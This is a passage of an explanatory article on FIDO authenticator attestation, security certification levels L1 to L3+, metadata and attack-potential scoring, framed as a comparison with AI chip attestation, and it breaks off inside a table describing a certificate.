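# FIDO authenticator certification levels and metadata, and whether AI chip attestations could be judged the same way

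## How a website learns which device it is dealing with

FIDO authentication lets people log in to a website with a cryptographic key held on a device instead of a password. The FIDO Alliance, an industry association of device makers, software companies and online services, develops the standards and certifies login devices from many vendors at graded security levels. It also publishes a signed list of each model's characteristics, its certification and any flaws found since. Websites, employers and public agencies can use the list to decide which devices to accept.

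FIDO calls the device an authenticator. It is the hardware and software that holds a user's login keys and signs with them, such as a security key or a component of a phone. The relying party is the website, employer or agency that decides whether to accept the authenticator. An attestation is a signed statement by a device about what it is or what state it is in.

AI chips (accelerators) can also produce attestations, and a verifier checking them may face hardware from several vendors, each with its own kind of security evidence. Could the verifier use FIDO's method to judge the assurance each vendor offers? What would have to change, and where does the comparison with authenticators fail?

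### One registration, step by step

FIDO2 is the current family of FIDO protocols. Its browser-facing half is a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard, *Web Authentication* (2026). A user registers an authenticator once with each site and logs in with it from then on. The site learns what kind of device the authenticator is during registration, which runs as follows.

1. The site's server generates a random challenge of at least 16 bytes. It sends the challenge to the browser with the site's name, the user's account details, the signature algorithms it accepts and its preference about attestation.
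2. The browser finds an authenticator. It packs the challenge and the site's web address into a small record and passes on a hash of that record, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the contents.
3. The user approves with a touch, a PIN or a fingerprint, depending on the device.
4. The authenticator generates a new key pair for this site alone. In the ordinary case the private key never leaves the device.
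5. The authenticator assembles a reply containing the new public key and its AAGUID, the number that identifies its model. It signs the reply, together with the browser's hash, using a separate attestation key that the vendor provided.
6. The server checks that the challenge is the one it sent and that the web address is its own. It then verifies the attestation signature and traces the accompanying certificate back to a vendor certificate that it trusts. If everything holds, it stores the public key with the user's account.

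W3C divides the server's part of registration into 29 steps, four of which deal with the attestation. At later logins, the server sends a fresh challenge, the device signs it with the private key, and the server checks the signature with the stored public key.

The AAGUID is a 128-bit number. Under the FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Metadata Statement* (2025), a manufacturer must give the same AAGUID to all substantially identical authenticators it makes and a different one to every other type. For example, the page *KEY-ID FIDO2 Authenticator* in Token2's FIDO metadata viewer lists d91c5288-0ef0-49b7-b8ae-21ca0aa6b3f3 as the AAGUID of the device of that name, which is external and wired.

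A website needs the certificate chain to back up an AAGUID, because any program can send the same 16 bytes. Where one vendor root certificate covers several models, W3C recommends that the attestation certificate also contain the AAGUID, so that the server can compare the two copies. Without the second copy, an attacker who extracted a key from the vendor's weakest model could pass it off as the strongest model.

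A site can decline attestation, and some authenticators provide none. Others use self attestation, in which the device signs with the new login key instead of a vendor's attestation key. Such a device can misreport its own properties, as SandboxAQ's *To attest or not to attest, this is the question* notes, so self attestation is little better than none. When a server receives an attestation it does not trust, W3C advises it to refuse the registration. A site with a looser policy may still accept the key and treat it as self-attested.

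### What the signature proves

If all the checks succeed, they show that someone holding an attestation key the vendor certified for this model signed the new public key in answer to this challenge. If the attestation key has stayed inside the vendor's devices, the signer was a genuine device of that model rather than a program imitating one, and the user's new private key was generated in hardware or software of that design.

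That inference holds only if the vendor has issued its certificates solely for the devices it claims and nobody has extracted the attestation key from one of them. The server cannot check either condition. W3C also warns that an attestation does not show that the device that answered is the one the user meant to register. Malicious code in the site's own page could substitute an attacker's authenticator, along with a valid attestation from it. The site has to protect the exchange by other means, such as an encrypted connection.

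Even when all these checks pass, the server can identify the authenticator's model but not how well it resists attack. One authenticator may keep its keys in ordinary phone storage, while another keeps them in a secure element, a chip built to protect keys against physical attack, as in a bank card. Signatures from both can pass the same checks.

### Where certification and metadata come in

The FIDO Alliance's white paper *FIDO Attestation* describes attestation as a way for relying parties to verify that login keys are held in properly implemented, certified devices. To do this, a relying party also needs a record of which models are certified and for what. W3C does not require a particular source for this information, but names the FIDO Alliance's metadata service as one option.

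The vendor designs the authenticator, chooses its AAGUID, and writes a metadata statement, a structured description of the model that includes the certificates needed to check its attestations. It submits the statement to the FIDO Alliance as part of certification. According to a May 2026 review draft of the Alliance's authenticator requirements, the Alliance's own security secretariat reviews the design documents at L1, the lowest level, and the vendor must engage a test laboratory accredited by the Alliance for every other level. At all levels, the Alliance issues the certification and charges the vendor a fee. It then publishes the metadata statement, with dated status reports, in a single signed file called the metadata BLOB.

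The relying party downloads this file and sets a policy on which models it will accept. When a registration arrives, its server looks up the AAGUID, finds the vendor's certificates, verifies the signature and compares the model with the policy. The FIDO Alliance says the server can optionally also give the model a risk or trust score and consult third-party databases, for instance to check whether the model meets a particular industry's rules. The user, who in the consumer market chooses and buys the device, need not see any of this unless a site rejects the device.

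The KEY-ID entry on the Token2 page lists hardware key protection with a secure element, but certification only at L1. The FIDO Alliance's examples for its top levels include certified secure elements, so a site that relied only on the hardware description could easily rank the device above its certified level.

### Why many devices share one attestation key

If every device had its own attestation key, the matching certificate would work as a serial number, and two sites could compare the certificates they received at registration to discover that two accounts belong to the same person. Login keys do not raise this problem, because the device makes a new pair for each site. FIDO's usual solution for attestation keys is for the vendor to put the same key and certificate in a whole batch of devices. As Yuriy Ackermann (2019) explained on the W3C working group's mailing list, each new batch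 gets a new key pair and certificate, and all of them chain to the same vendor root, which the metadata statement generally contains. A relying party that trusts the root can therefore check devices from later batches as well.

The minimum batch is 100,000 devices. The rule comes from the specification for UAF, an older FIDO protocol, and Ackermann described it as mandatory for all FIDO protocols. It is less clear how strictly it applies in practice. Yubico's *WebAuthn Attestation and Authenticator Metadata*, documentation from a maker of security keys, treats the figure as a recommendation. Cloudflare, a web infrastructure company that checks attestations as a relying party, calls it a requirement but adds that vendors have not always met it, since some may never sell enough devices to fill a batch. The privacy of a small vendor's customers depends on the batch size, which no website can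 check during registration because the certificate does not show it.

A larger batch gives more privacy, but it also means that more devices are affected if the shared key is stolen. An attacker who extracts the key from a single device can sign for any number of imitations, and relying parties cannot tell these from the genuine devices in the batch. Rolf Lindemann (2019) also argued for an upper limit on batch size, of perhaps some millions, because a key shared by more devices is a more attractive target. Ackermann gave the example of a manufacturer that puts one key into ten million devices and has all ten million revoked after one compromise. With one key per 100,000 devices, the manufacturer would use a hundred keys, and one compromised key would affect one per cent of the devices.

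Emil Lundberg, an editor of the W3C standard, thought the danger was less serious. He argued that registrations are fairly rare, that a leaked attestation key matters only to relying parties that check attestations, and that the damage depends on how long the leak goes unnoticed. He thought batch sizes should be left to a certification body such as FIDO rather than set in the web standard.

Other designs are meant to avoid this trade-off. W3C supports one for computers with a Trusted Platform Module, a standard security component. The module has a unique key but uses it only with a certification service, which issues separate certificates for the device to show to websites. Everyone has to trust that service and be able to reach it. Lindemann preferred a scheme called ECDAA, in which each device has its own attestation key and mathematical blinding keeps sites from linking its attestations.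 The FIDO Alliance's metadata format still has a field for ECDAA, but W3C's current list of attestation types omits it.

### Enterprise attestation

An employer often wants to identify the individual device, for example to accept only the security key it posted to a particular employee. Enterprise attestation makes this possible by giving each authenticator a unique attestation. Ping Identity's *PingOne Platform APIs*, the documentation of a commercial login service, describes it as a setting for verifying that the organisation itself provided the authenticator.

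Both standards bodies restrict such attestations because ordinary websites could use them to track people. W3C forbids browsers to deliver one unless the browser or authenticator is configured to allow it for the requesting site. Under the FIDO Alliance draft, either the vendor writes a fixed list of permitted sites into the device at the enterprise's request, or the enterprise keeps the list in the browsers and computers it manages.

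Authenticators for the open consumer market must not support the feature. If their firmware contains it anyway, the vendor must disable it so that only the vendor or its delegates can switch it on. Even a device sold for enterprise use must not expose any other identifier that several sites could use to recognize the same device.

### Origins of the program

The metadata service is older than the security levels. In November 2014 the FIDO Alliance specified it for UAF as a signed table of contents that pointed relying parties to the metadata statement for each model. It already included status codes for problems such as malware that bypasses user verification or a compromised attestation key. It left the decision to relying parties, which could ignore the service or get metadata directly from vendors. For certification, the 2014 codes showed only whether a model was FIDO-certified.

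The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Authenticator Security Requirements* (2017) then set out certification levels. At L1, an authenticator could run under the ordinary operating system of a phone or computer. From L2 upwards, it had to run in a restricted operating environment, a part of the device isolated from the main operating system.

The Alliance opened certification at L1 and L2 in 2018 and announced the first ten certified products. Biometric Update's *FIDO Alliance introduces multi-level authenticator certification program* listed six organisations with L1 certificates, including Sharp, one with an L2 certificate, Feitian Technologies, and six accredited laboratories. Brett McDowell, then the Alliance's executive director, said that the market required "a more transparent view into the security of FIDO Certified authenticators". He presented the levels and the metadata service as parts of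 one system for risk decisions. At the launch, Infosecurity Magazine's *FIDO Alliance Expands Authenticator Certifications* gave the example of a service requiring a higher certification for financial transactions than for general account information. The scale has since grown to six grades (L1, L1+, L2, L2+, L3 and L3+), each of which assumes a more capable attacker than the one below it.

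## Choosing a security level and knowing what it claims

A certified authenticator must reach L1, and the vendor decides whether to seek a higher level. A low level may therefore mean weak hardware, or good hardware that nobody has evaluated at a higher level. In its example platforms, the FIDO Alliance places even a smart card or secure element at L2 by default, and at L3 or L3+ only if the component already has an outside certificate.

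The table condenses the attackers, hardware and checks that the Alliance describes in version 1.6 of its requirements.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | What the authenticator needs | Who checks it, and how |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Ordinary apps without special privileges, and copying of data, on a genuine system | Any hardware or software | FIDO's security secretariat reviews design documents |
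| L1+ | Malware that temporarily gains high privileges on the operating system | Software hardened to protect itself | An accredited laboratory does penetration testing |
| L2 | Malware with permanent control of the operating system, including its kernel | A restricted operating environment, which may share processor and memory with the main system | An accredited laboratory reviews design documents |
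| L2+ | Malware that also controls the hypervisor, the layer beneath the operating system | A restricted operating environment with fully isolated resources | Nobody yet |
| L3 | Someone who has the device and attacks it without opening the chip | An environment that resists physical attack, with an outside certificate | An accredited laboratory does penetration testing |
| L3+ | Someone who has the device and attacks the inside of the chip | A certified secure element or similar component | An accredited laboratory does penetration testing |

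Certification does not guarantee that a device is secure. Under its certification policy, the FIDO Alliance (2025) accepts no legal or financial responsibility to a relying party for losses from a successful attack, whatever the device's level.

### L1 and L1+

L1 covers network attacks on many users at once, such as phishing, and interference from ordinary apps on the user's device. An authenticator fails L1 if other applications or users can easily access its keys. It may rely on the operating system to keep them out, so an L1 certificate gives no assurance if malware has taken over the phone's operating system.

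L1+ is for software-only authenticators that must withstand a compromised operating system. The FIDO Alliance's *Authenticator Level 1+* page describes them as similar to L1 authenticators with white-box cryptography added. This technique scrambles a secret key into the code that uses it, so even someone who can watch every step of the program has trouble extracting the key. Vendors also obfuscate the code, make it detect debuggers and tie it to one device. The Alliance does not prescribe these techniques but thinks a vendor is unlikely to reach L1+ without them.

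The laboratory then tries to break the product. The FIDO Alliance's May 2026 draft allows 40 person-days for this, within ten weeks. The vendor supplies the compiled program for iOS or Android, or a demonstration app if the product is a kit for other developers. The testers try to reverse-engineer and modify the program, spy on data passing between its parts, and extract keys from storage or while the program runs. They also attack the white-box cryptography by statistical analysis and by inducing faults in its calculations. Because testing time is limited, a product could pass and still be vulnerable to an attack that takes a skilled team several months.

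### L2 and L2+

L2 requires an authenticator to keep its keys and run its entire program in a restricted operating environment. The authenticator must also support attestation.

The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Authenticator Allowed Restricted Operating Environments List* (2025) names the environments that qualify. They include Intel's SGX, the security processor in AMD chips, Trusted Platform Modules, secure elements and ARM TrustZone, which divides a phone's processor into a normal and a secure part. An ordinary microcontroller can also qualify if its processor and memory are in one package that outsiders cannot read, it checks its own software at start-up, nobody can install applications on it and it has no network software. The microcontroller need not resist tampering, and this entry suits a small USB security key. If a design fits none of the named technologies, the vendor can submit a detailed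 description, and the security secretariat decides whether the environment qualifies.

Approval of a technology covers every authenticator that uses it. For instance, the Alliance accepts all firmware running on TrustZone hardware without requiring a separate certificate for the firmware. Two phones can therefore both meet this condition for L2 even if one has much better-written firmware than the other.

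The list also shows that hardware descriptions are an imperfect guide to certification level. It assigns each technology a key protection type, which a vendor can state in its metadata. It classes Trusted Platform Modules and Windows 10's virtualization-based security as software protection, although both qualify for L2. A relying party that accepted only hardware protection could therefore reject L2-certified devices, and it could also overrate the L1-certified KEY-ID device.

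An L2 certificate is reasonable evidence that malware cannot copy the login key, but weaker evidence of where a particular signed message came from. According to a note in the FIDO Alliance draft, only authenticators at L2+ and above must restrict the key to signing valid FIDO messages. At L1, L1+ and L2, software outside the authenticator may put together the message that the key signs.

Vendors cannot yet apply for L2+ certification. The FIDO Alliance expects the level to cover "substantial attacks" by people with limited skills and resources, but its working group has not yet agreed on what that means. The Alliance's program overview, *Security Certification*, lists only the other five levels. For now, a relying party that demands at least L2+ will accept only L3 and L3+.

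### L3 and L3+

Up to L2, the Alliance focuses mostly on attacks that spread by software. Those levels don't address a thief who takes a laptop and probes the connection between its processor and its memory. L3 and L3+ also cover attackers who have physical access to the device.

The FIDO Alliance's example of an attacker at L3 is a skilled amateur who works on the circuit board for hours or days with standard laboratory equipment. The attacker can connect instruments to a chip's pins but does not open the chip. The attacks include measuring the signals the device gives off and, to a limited extent, disturbing the chip so that it makes a revealing mistake. An authenticator can meet L3 without a secure element. *Authenticator Level 3*, a FIDO Alliance page, gives the example of a processor that encrypts its external memory and checks it for changes, in a casing that is hard to open without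 leaving visible traces.

At L3+ the attacker is a trained professional who opens the chip's package and works directly on the silicon. According to the FIDO Alliance's *Authenticator Level 3+* page, this attacker also has professional electronic equipment and weeks to months to work. The page's example of a suitable product is an authenticator on a secure element or Trusted Platform Module with a Common Criteria certificate (explained below). Products at this level are on the market. *SECORA ID V2 Platform Enables FIDO Level 3+ Secured Authentication* (Microwaves & RF, 2025) reported that the chip maker Infineon had the first L3+ certificates for version 2.1 of CTAP, the protocol between a browser or computer and an authenticator. Eviden, a technology company, has an L3+ product on the same chip platform.

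### Strength of protection and depth of checking

L2 ranks above L1+ because hardware isolation protects better than hardened software, but the L2 evaluation is shallower. At L2 the laboratory reads the vendor's design documents, while at L1+ it spends weeks attacking the product.

The FIDO Alliance has five grades for how closely someone examines an individual requirement:

- A0: the vendor asserts that the authenticator complies, and demonstrates it during the ordinary functional tests.
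- A1: the security secretariat confirms that the vendor's explanation is sufficient.
- A2: a laboratory confirms that design documents describe how the authenticator meets the requirement.
- A3: the laboratory also reviews the relevant source code or circuit design.
- A4: the laboratory also operates the authenticator and checks what it does.

A laboratory working at A2 can find a flaw in the design, but it can easily miss a programming mistake that the documents do not reveal, such as a missing check in the code. Penetration testing has some chance of finding that mistake. However, testing cannot give a software authenticator a separate place to run, and an attacker with lasting control of the phone can study the program indefinitely.

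A relying party worried about persistent malware thus has reason to prefer L2. If it is more worried about careless implementation, it may want evidence that someone has attacked the product, but penetration testing for hardware authenticators starts only at L3. L2+ would presumably fill this gap, since the Alliance also foresees penetration testing there in its requirements. A policy of "L2 or better" still makes sense, but it ranks devices by the attacker they are designed to resist, not by how hard anyone has tried to break them.

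### Which version of the requirements applies

The highest-numbered final version of the requirements is 1.6, dated 12 March 2025. Version 1.7, dated 6 May 2026, is a review draft that the FIDO Alliance does not intend as a basis for products. The penetration-testing budget quoted above comes from that draft and could still change.

The FIDO Alliance published version 1.5.1 as a final document on 16 October 2025, seven months after version 1.6. Version 1.5.1 remains relevant because an exception described below applies only to products that comply with it.

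Different levels can also use different versions of the security requirements. In the 2021 edition, the FIDO Alliance listed version 1.5.0 for L1+ and version 1.4.0 for L1, L2, L3 and L3+. To identify the text a device was judged against, a reader needs the certificate number and not just the level, because the number includes the versions of the requirements and of the test procedures.

### Companion programs

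The FIDO Alliance requires a companion program for certification at L3 or L3+. Evaluating a chip's physical defences from scratch would take a lot of work, and the Alliance has no established process for it. Instead, the vendor builds on a component that an outside scheme has already examined, and FIDO's accredited laboratory evaluates what that scheme did not cover.

Most companion programs use Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products. A protection profile is a set of requirements for a type of product, such as smartcard chips. A vendor writes a security target for its own product, describing the product and listing the requirements the vendor claims it meets. A laboratory then evaluates the product against this document.

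That evaluation includes a vulnerability analysis (AVA_VAN), graded from 1 to 5 by how capable an attacker the product must resist. AVA_VAN.3 means resisting an "enhanced-basic" attacker, AVA_VAN.4 a "moderate" one and AVA_VAN.5 a "high" one. L3 requires at least AVA_VAN.3, and L3+ requires at least AVA_VAN.4. An L3+ label therefore does not distinguish a chip that passed at AVA_VAN.4 from one that passed at AVA_VAN.5. To find out which grade a chip passed, a relying party would have to look up the outside certificates listed on the FIDO certificate.

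Version 1.6 of the requirements accepts four profiles:

- The Security IC Platform profile covers the chip itself, for L3 or L3+.
- The Java Card profile covers cards that can run small applications, for L3 or L3+.
- The 3S in SoC profile covers a secure subsystem inside a larger chip, such as a phone's main processor, for L3 or L3+.
- The TEE profile from GlobalPlatform, an industry body for secure chips and isolated environments, covers a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a main processor. It is available for L3 only.

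None of these four profiles is specific to FIDO, so the vendor has to use a mapping table to match each FIDO requirement to the part of the outside evaluation that addresses it. If the profile has nothing suitable for a requirement, its entry in the table is "NOT COVERED". The authenticator's own software must then meet that requirement, the vendor must add it to the security target, and the FIDO laboratory must verify it.

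Two requirements in the FIDO Alliance draft illustrate this. The first is that vendors must document whether an authenticator works as a first or a second login factor. The Java Card and TEE profiles cover this requirement, but the chip and 3S profiles do not. The second is that an authenticator used only as a second factor must not store user names in the data structure that holds a login key. None of the four profiles covers this requirement, so even the most thorough chip certification does not help meet it.

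A Common Criteria certificate does not by itself give a device a FIDO level, because the Common Criteria evaluation may have covered only the chip, while the authenticator also includes the software that handles registrations and logins. Any component inside the authenticator's boundary that the certificate doesn't cover needs an evaluation under FIDO's program.

### The 2025 exception

A protection profile can itself be certified. Evaluators check that its requirements are complete and consistent before anyone uses it to judge products. In October 2025 the FIDO Alliance changed its policy to admit a companion program whose profile is not certified.

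The profile is GlobalPlatform's *FIDO2 SE Protection Profile* (2024), which went out for public review that September. Unlike the four general profiles, it is specific to FIDO2 authenticators on secure elements. Vendors can use it for L3 or L3+ if the product implements CTAP 2.1 and complies with version 1.5.1 of the requirements. They still have to complete the mapping table and write a security target based on the profile. The exception has no end date.

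The product's test is no easier, because a laboratory must still carry out penetration testing and the thresholds remain AVA_VAN.3 for L3 and AVA_VAN.4 for L3+. However, the profile does not get an independent check. If it omits a requirement that matters, the omission can be caught only through the mapping table or by the laboratory. A cautious relying party could treat the two routes differently. It could not distinguish them by level alone, but the FIDO certificate names the companion program and the certificate number contains an abbreviation for it.

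### How attack potential works

Terms such as "enhanced-basic" come from a system for scoring attacks. Evaluators assign points to an attack for the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access and equipment it needs. The total is called the attack potential, and a higher total means a more demanding attack.

During an L3 or L3+ evaluation, the scores determine whether the attacks a laboratory finds are hard enough for the device to pass. After certification, the Alliance scores newly discovered flaws the same way, and the vendor's repair deadline depends on the score.

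The FIDO Alliance uses different tables for different levels. At L1 and L2 it takes its scale from the general Common Criteria method.

| Factor | Points on the L1/L2 scale |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0; a week 1; a fortnight 2; a month 4; then 7, 10, 13, 15 and 17 for up to two, three, four, five and six months; longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; multiple experts 8 |
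| Knowledge of the product | Public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unnecessary or unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0; specialized 4; bespoke 7; multiple bespoke 9 |
| **Result** | 0–9 Basic; 10–13 Enhanced-Basic; 14–19 Moderate; 20–24 High; 25 or more Beyond High |

A layman who could break a device within a day, with public information, ordinary equipment and unlimited access, would score 0. An expert who did it in the same time with specialized equipment would score 10, just enough for Enhanced-Basic.

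The L1+ scale divides an attack into two phases. Identification means finding the attack and showing that it is possible, and exploitation means using it against a target. The total score is the sum of the points from both phases.

| Factor on the L1+ scale | Points for identification | Points for exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to an hour 0; a day 1; a week 2; a month 3; longer 5 | Up to an hour 0; a day 2; a week 4; a month 6; longer 8 |
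| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 2; expert 5; multiple experts 7 | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 5; multiple experts 7 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0; restricted 2; sensitive 4; critical 6 | The same |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 2; difficult 4 | Unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 3; difficult 5 |
| Equipment | Standard 0; specialized 1; bespoke 2 | Standard 0; specialized 3; bespoke 5 |
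| Replicability | Not scored | Easy 0; moderate 3; difficult 6 |

A total of 11 points or fewer is labeled No Rating, 12 to 25 is Basic, 26 to 32 is Moderate, and anything above 32 is High.

Replicability, the additional factor, reflects how easily an attack on one copy of the software carries over to other copies. Attacks on hardened software usually take several steps, such as removing the obfuscation and then extracting the key. Under the FIDO Alliance's *FIDO L1+ Application of Attack Potential* (2021), evaluators score only complete attacks and count every step, so defeating the obfuscation alone would not receive a score.

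For L3+, and for L3 devices that use a Common Criteria companion program, the Alliance uses a scale developed for smartcards.

| Factor on the smartcard scale | Points for identification | Points for exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under an hour 0; a day 1; a week 2; a month 3; longer 5 | Under an hour 0; a day 3; a week 4; a month 6; longer 8 |
| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 2; expert 5; multiple experts 7 | Layman 0; proficient 2; expert 4; multiple experts 6 |
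| Knowledge of the product | Public 0; restricted 2; sensitive 4; critical 6; very critical hardware design 9 | Public 0; restricted 2; sensitive 3; critical 5 |
| Access | Under 10 samples 0; under 30 samples 1; under 100 samples 2; over 100 samples 3 | Under 10 samples 0; under 30 samples 2; under 100 samples 4; over 100 samples 6 |
| Equipment | None 0; standard 1; specialized 3; bespoke 5; multiple bespoke 7 | None 0; standard 2; specialized 4; bespoke 6; multiple bespoke 8 |
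| Open samples | Public 0; reserved 2; sensitive 4; critical 6 | Not scored |

A total below 16 points gets No Rating. A total of 16 to 20 is rated Basic, 21 to 24 Enhanced Basic, 25 to 30 Moderate, and above 30 High.

Access here means the number of devices the attacker needs, because physical attacks often destroy chips. Open samples are test units on which the attacker can run code they choose. The points reflect how hard such units are to get.

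The scales also score attack time differently. On the L1/L2 scale, an attack that takes six months gets ten more points than one that takes two months. The L1+ and smartcard scales give the same points for any time longer than a month.

### One attack on three scales

Suppose an expert can break an authenticator in a week, using public information and specialized equipment, with easy access to the device. For the two-phase scales, I also assume that identification and exploitation each take a week and need the same expertise and equipment. I assume the attack is moderately replicable and needs fewer than ten samples, and that any open samples are publicly available.

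| Factor | L1/L2 scale | L1+ scale | Smartcard scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 1 | 2 + 4 = 6 | 2 + 4 = 6 |
| Expert | 6 | 5 + 5 = 10 | 5 + 4 = 9 |
| Public knowledge | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Easy access, or under ten samples | 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 |
| Specialized equipment | 4 | 1 + 3 = 4 | 3 + 4 = 7 |
| Moderate replicability | – | 3 | – |
| Public open samples | – | – | 0 |
| **Total** | **12** | **25** | **22** |
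| **Label** | Enhanced-Basic | Basic | Enhanced Basic |
| **Meaning of the label** | Attacker needed | Attacker resisted | Attacker resisted |

The last row matters most because the same label has opposite meanings on the two scales. On the L1/L2 scale, the label describes the attacker needed to exploit the flaw. A score of 12 means that an Enhanced-Basic attacker can succeed, so the device resists only Basic attackers. On the smartcard scale, the label describes the attacker whom the device resists. If this were the easiest attack a laboratory could find, the score of 22 would mean that the device resists an Enhanced-Basic attacker.

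Rewording the L1/L2 result as "resists Basic" makes it match the L1+ result, but only in wording. The L1+ scale has no Enhanced-Basic category, and its Basic range runs from 12 to 25 points. The example is at the top of that range. If the attack were difficult to replicate, it would score 28 and count as Moderate.

A numeric score is also ambiguous unless its scale is given. A score of 25 is Beyond High on the L1/L2 scale, Basic on the L1+ scale and Moderate on the smartcard scale.

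On the smartcard scale, 22 points would be enough for AVA_VAN.3, and so for L3, but three points short of the Moderate range that AVA_VAN.4 and L3+ require. The result also depends on how the work is divided between identification and exploitation. Suppose the expert still needs a week and specialized equipment to find the attack, but then publishes instructions that a proficient person can follow within a day with standard equipment. Identification still scores 10 (2 for time, 5 for expertise and 3 for equipment), but exploitation falls from 12 to 7 (3 for time, 2 for expertise and 2 for equipment). The total of 17 is in the Basic range, so the device would fail L3.

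Even L3 certificates do not all use the same scale. When the companion program is GlobalPlatform's trusted execution environment (TEE) profile, evaluators use a TEE table instead of the smartcard table. A relying party can compare the level of a phone that reached L3 this way with that of a security key that reached it through a certified chip, but it needs to know which table applied to each before comparing their scores.

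## Getting a device certified and keeping the certificate

To get an L2 certificate for a USB security key it has built, a company goes through six steps under the FIDO Alliance's certification policy.

1. The company checks that the key follows the FIDO protocols. It runs conformance tests itself and then shows, in an interoperability test, that the key works with other vendors' products.
2. It applies for security certification and signs a nondisclosure agreement with the Alliance. The Alliance's certification secretariat must approve the application before the evaluation can begin.
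3. It draws the authenticator boundary, which separates the hardware and software under evaluation from everything else. It also fills in a questionnaire explaining how the key meets each requirement.
4. An accredited laboratory, which the company has chosen and hired, checks the answers by following FIDO's test procedures and writes an evaluation report.
5. The Alliance's security secretariat reviews the report and decides whether to approve it.
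6. The company requests the certificate, submits its documents and pays the fee. The certification secretariat checks that everything is complete and issues the certificate.

At L1, the security secretariat evaluates the questionnaire and writes the report itself. At L3 and L3+, the vendor completes a mapping table instead of the questionnaire.

If the company changes anything inside the boundary, it can't still call the key FIDO certified unless the Alliance reviews the change. A new feature outside the boundary normally needs only the lightest review, so a vendor has a reason to draw the boundary tightly, although the security requirements limit its choice.

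Once the laboratory has finished its work, the Alliance aims to decide within 30 days of receiving the final documents, though a dispute can delay the decision. If a document is missing or invalid, the Alliance rejects the request and explains why. The company can resubmit three times before the attempt counts as failed and the company has to pay again.

The company must also use a current version of the requirements. According to the FIDO Alliance's *Authenticator Security Levels* page, version 1.6 is active and version 1.5 expired on 10 July 2026. Vendors seeking L3 or L3+ must use version 1.5.1, which has no expiry date.

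### Checking one requirement at three levels

In the FIDO Alliance's May 2026 draft, each requirement has questions for the vendor and instructions for the tester. Each test has a grade from A0 (the vendor's own assertion) to A4 (a laboratory operating the device). A product therefore has no single grade. The vendor may only have asserted that it meets one requirement, while a laboratory has read the source code for another.

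Take the rule that other applications must not have easy access to the login keys. In outline, the check works like this:

- At L1, the vendor explains how it protects the keys. It might answer that the phone's operating system keeps them in a store that other apps cannot read. The security secretariat decides whether the explanation is sufficient.
- At L2, the vendor has to show that the keys stay inside a restricted operating environment that FIDO accepts. A laboratory looks for this in the design documents, but it does not attack the device.
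- At L3, the mapping table points to the part of an outside evaluation that already covers key storage, for instance in a certified chip. The laboratory checks the table and then tries to extract the keys, including by physical means.

A laboratory can sometimes reuse outside work for individual tests as well. At A3, it normally reviews source code or circuit design. It can skip that review if an evaluation under Common Criteria or FIPS 140-2, a US government standard for cryptographic modules, has already verified the requirement.

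The wording of a test instruction determines how much the laboratory must record. For "review", the tester confirms that the information exists and cites the passage. For "verify", the tester must set out the steps and reasoning in the report. "Conduct" can mean penetration testing, and "execute" means running a defined procedure. For both, the laboratory must keep evidence, but the draft only recommends a high-level summary in the report, so the secretariat may learn less about a penetration test than about a document analysis.

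### Can a relying party compare two laboratories' results?

The FIDO Alliance tries to make evaluations comparable by controlling who performs them. Under its *Laboratory Accreditation Process*, a laboratory must already be accredited under ISO 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, in a field such as cryptographic and security testing. It then signs legal agreements with the Alliance, completes training and takes a knowledge test. It must also undergo a renewal assessment every three years, according to the Alliance's *FIDO Security Laboratory Accreditation* page.

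All accredited laboratories use the same test procedures, and the security secretariat reviews every report. Approved evaluators can also discuss requirements and new threats in a closed group. An L2 certificate from one laboratory should therefore mean much the same as one from another.

However, the vendor chooses and pays the laboratory. A laboratory that fails too many products might lose customers, and a vendor that expects one laboratory to be strict can hire another. The secretariat's review should discourage lenient reports, and the Alliance's board can revoke certifications if it finds falsified documents. But the secretariat doesn't repeat the tests. For laboratory evaluations, the Alliance requires only the report at this stage, whereas at L1 the secretariat also has the completed questionnaire. The secretariat is therefore unlikely to find a weakness that the laboratory missed.

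Outsiders cannot easily check an evaluation, because the Alliance keeps the reports in an encrypted database that only its two secretariats can open. The certification secretariat regularly gives the Alliance's working group or board totals of requests, certificates and disputes, but the policy does not require pass rates by laboratory. The vendor receives a copy of its own report, so a large customer could ask to see it before placing an order.

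The Alliance is also close to the companies it oversees. Its member companies write the security requirements and supervise the certification program, and laboratories pay it for their accreditation. The security company atsec is both an accredited laboratory and a FIDO member. Members bring practical knowledge to the rules, but the program is supervised by an industry association rather than an independent regulator. A relying party has to trust the Alliance to notice if laboratories are too lenient with their clients, though this arrangement doesn't mean that they are.

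### What certification costs

The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Certification Fees* page lists these charges per product, in US dollars.

| Item | Member | Non-member |
|---|---|---|
| Functional certification, including L1 | 6,000 | 9,000 |
| Security certification at L1+ or higher | 9,000 | 13,500 |
| Derivative certification (for changes that do not affect security) | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Delta certification (for minor changes) | 1,200 | 1,800 |
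| Interoperability testing on demand | 3,000 | 3,000 |

Every level requires functional certification, so a member would presumably pay $15,000 to certify an L2 key and a non-member $22,500. The company also has to pay the laboratory a fee the two agree on.

The Alliance charges the same fee for L3+ as for L1+, so the difference in cost between these levels comes from the laboratory work, the hardware and any outside certificate. For example, GlobalPlatform (2025) charges members $29,000 and non-members $38,000 to certify a trusted execution environment, which can serve as the basis for L3. Like the Alliance's fees, these do not cover laboratory work. A phone maker that buys a chip with a certified environment may avoid this expense because the supplier has already paid it.

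### Reading a certificate line by line

On 17 June 2026, the Vietnamese company Mobile-ID received an L1 certificate for a software kit that lets developers build an authenticator into an Android app. The company's summary of the certificate is eight lines long.

| Line | Entry | What a relying party can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Trusted Key FIDO2 Authenticator for Android SDK | The certified product is a kit, so a finished app will also contain code from its own developer |
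| Legal entity | Mobile-ID Technologies and Services Joint Stock Company | Which company holds the certificate |
| Certificate number | FA001202600008 | How to find the official record |
| Issue date | 17 June 2026 | When the Alliance issued the certificate, but not which software build it examined |
| Program | FIDO User Authentication | The certificate is for login; the Alliance certifies biometric components separately |
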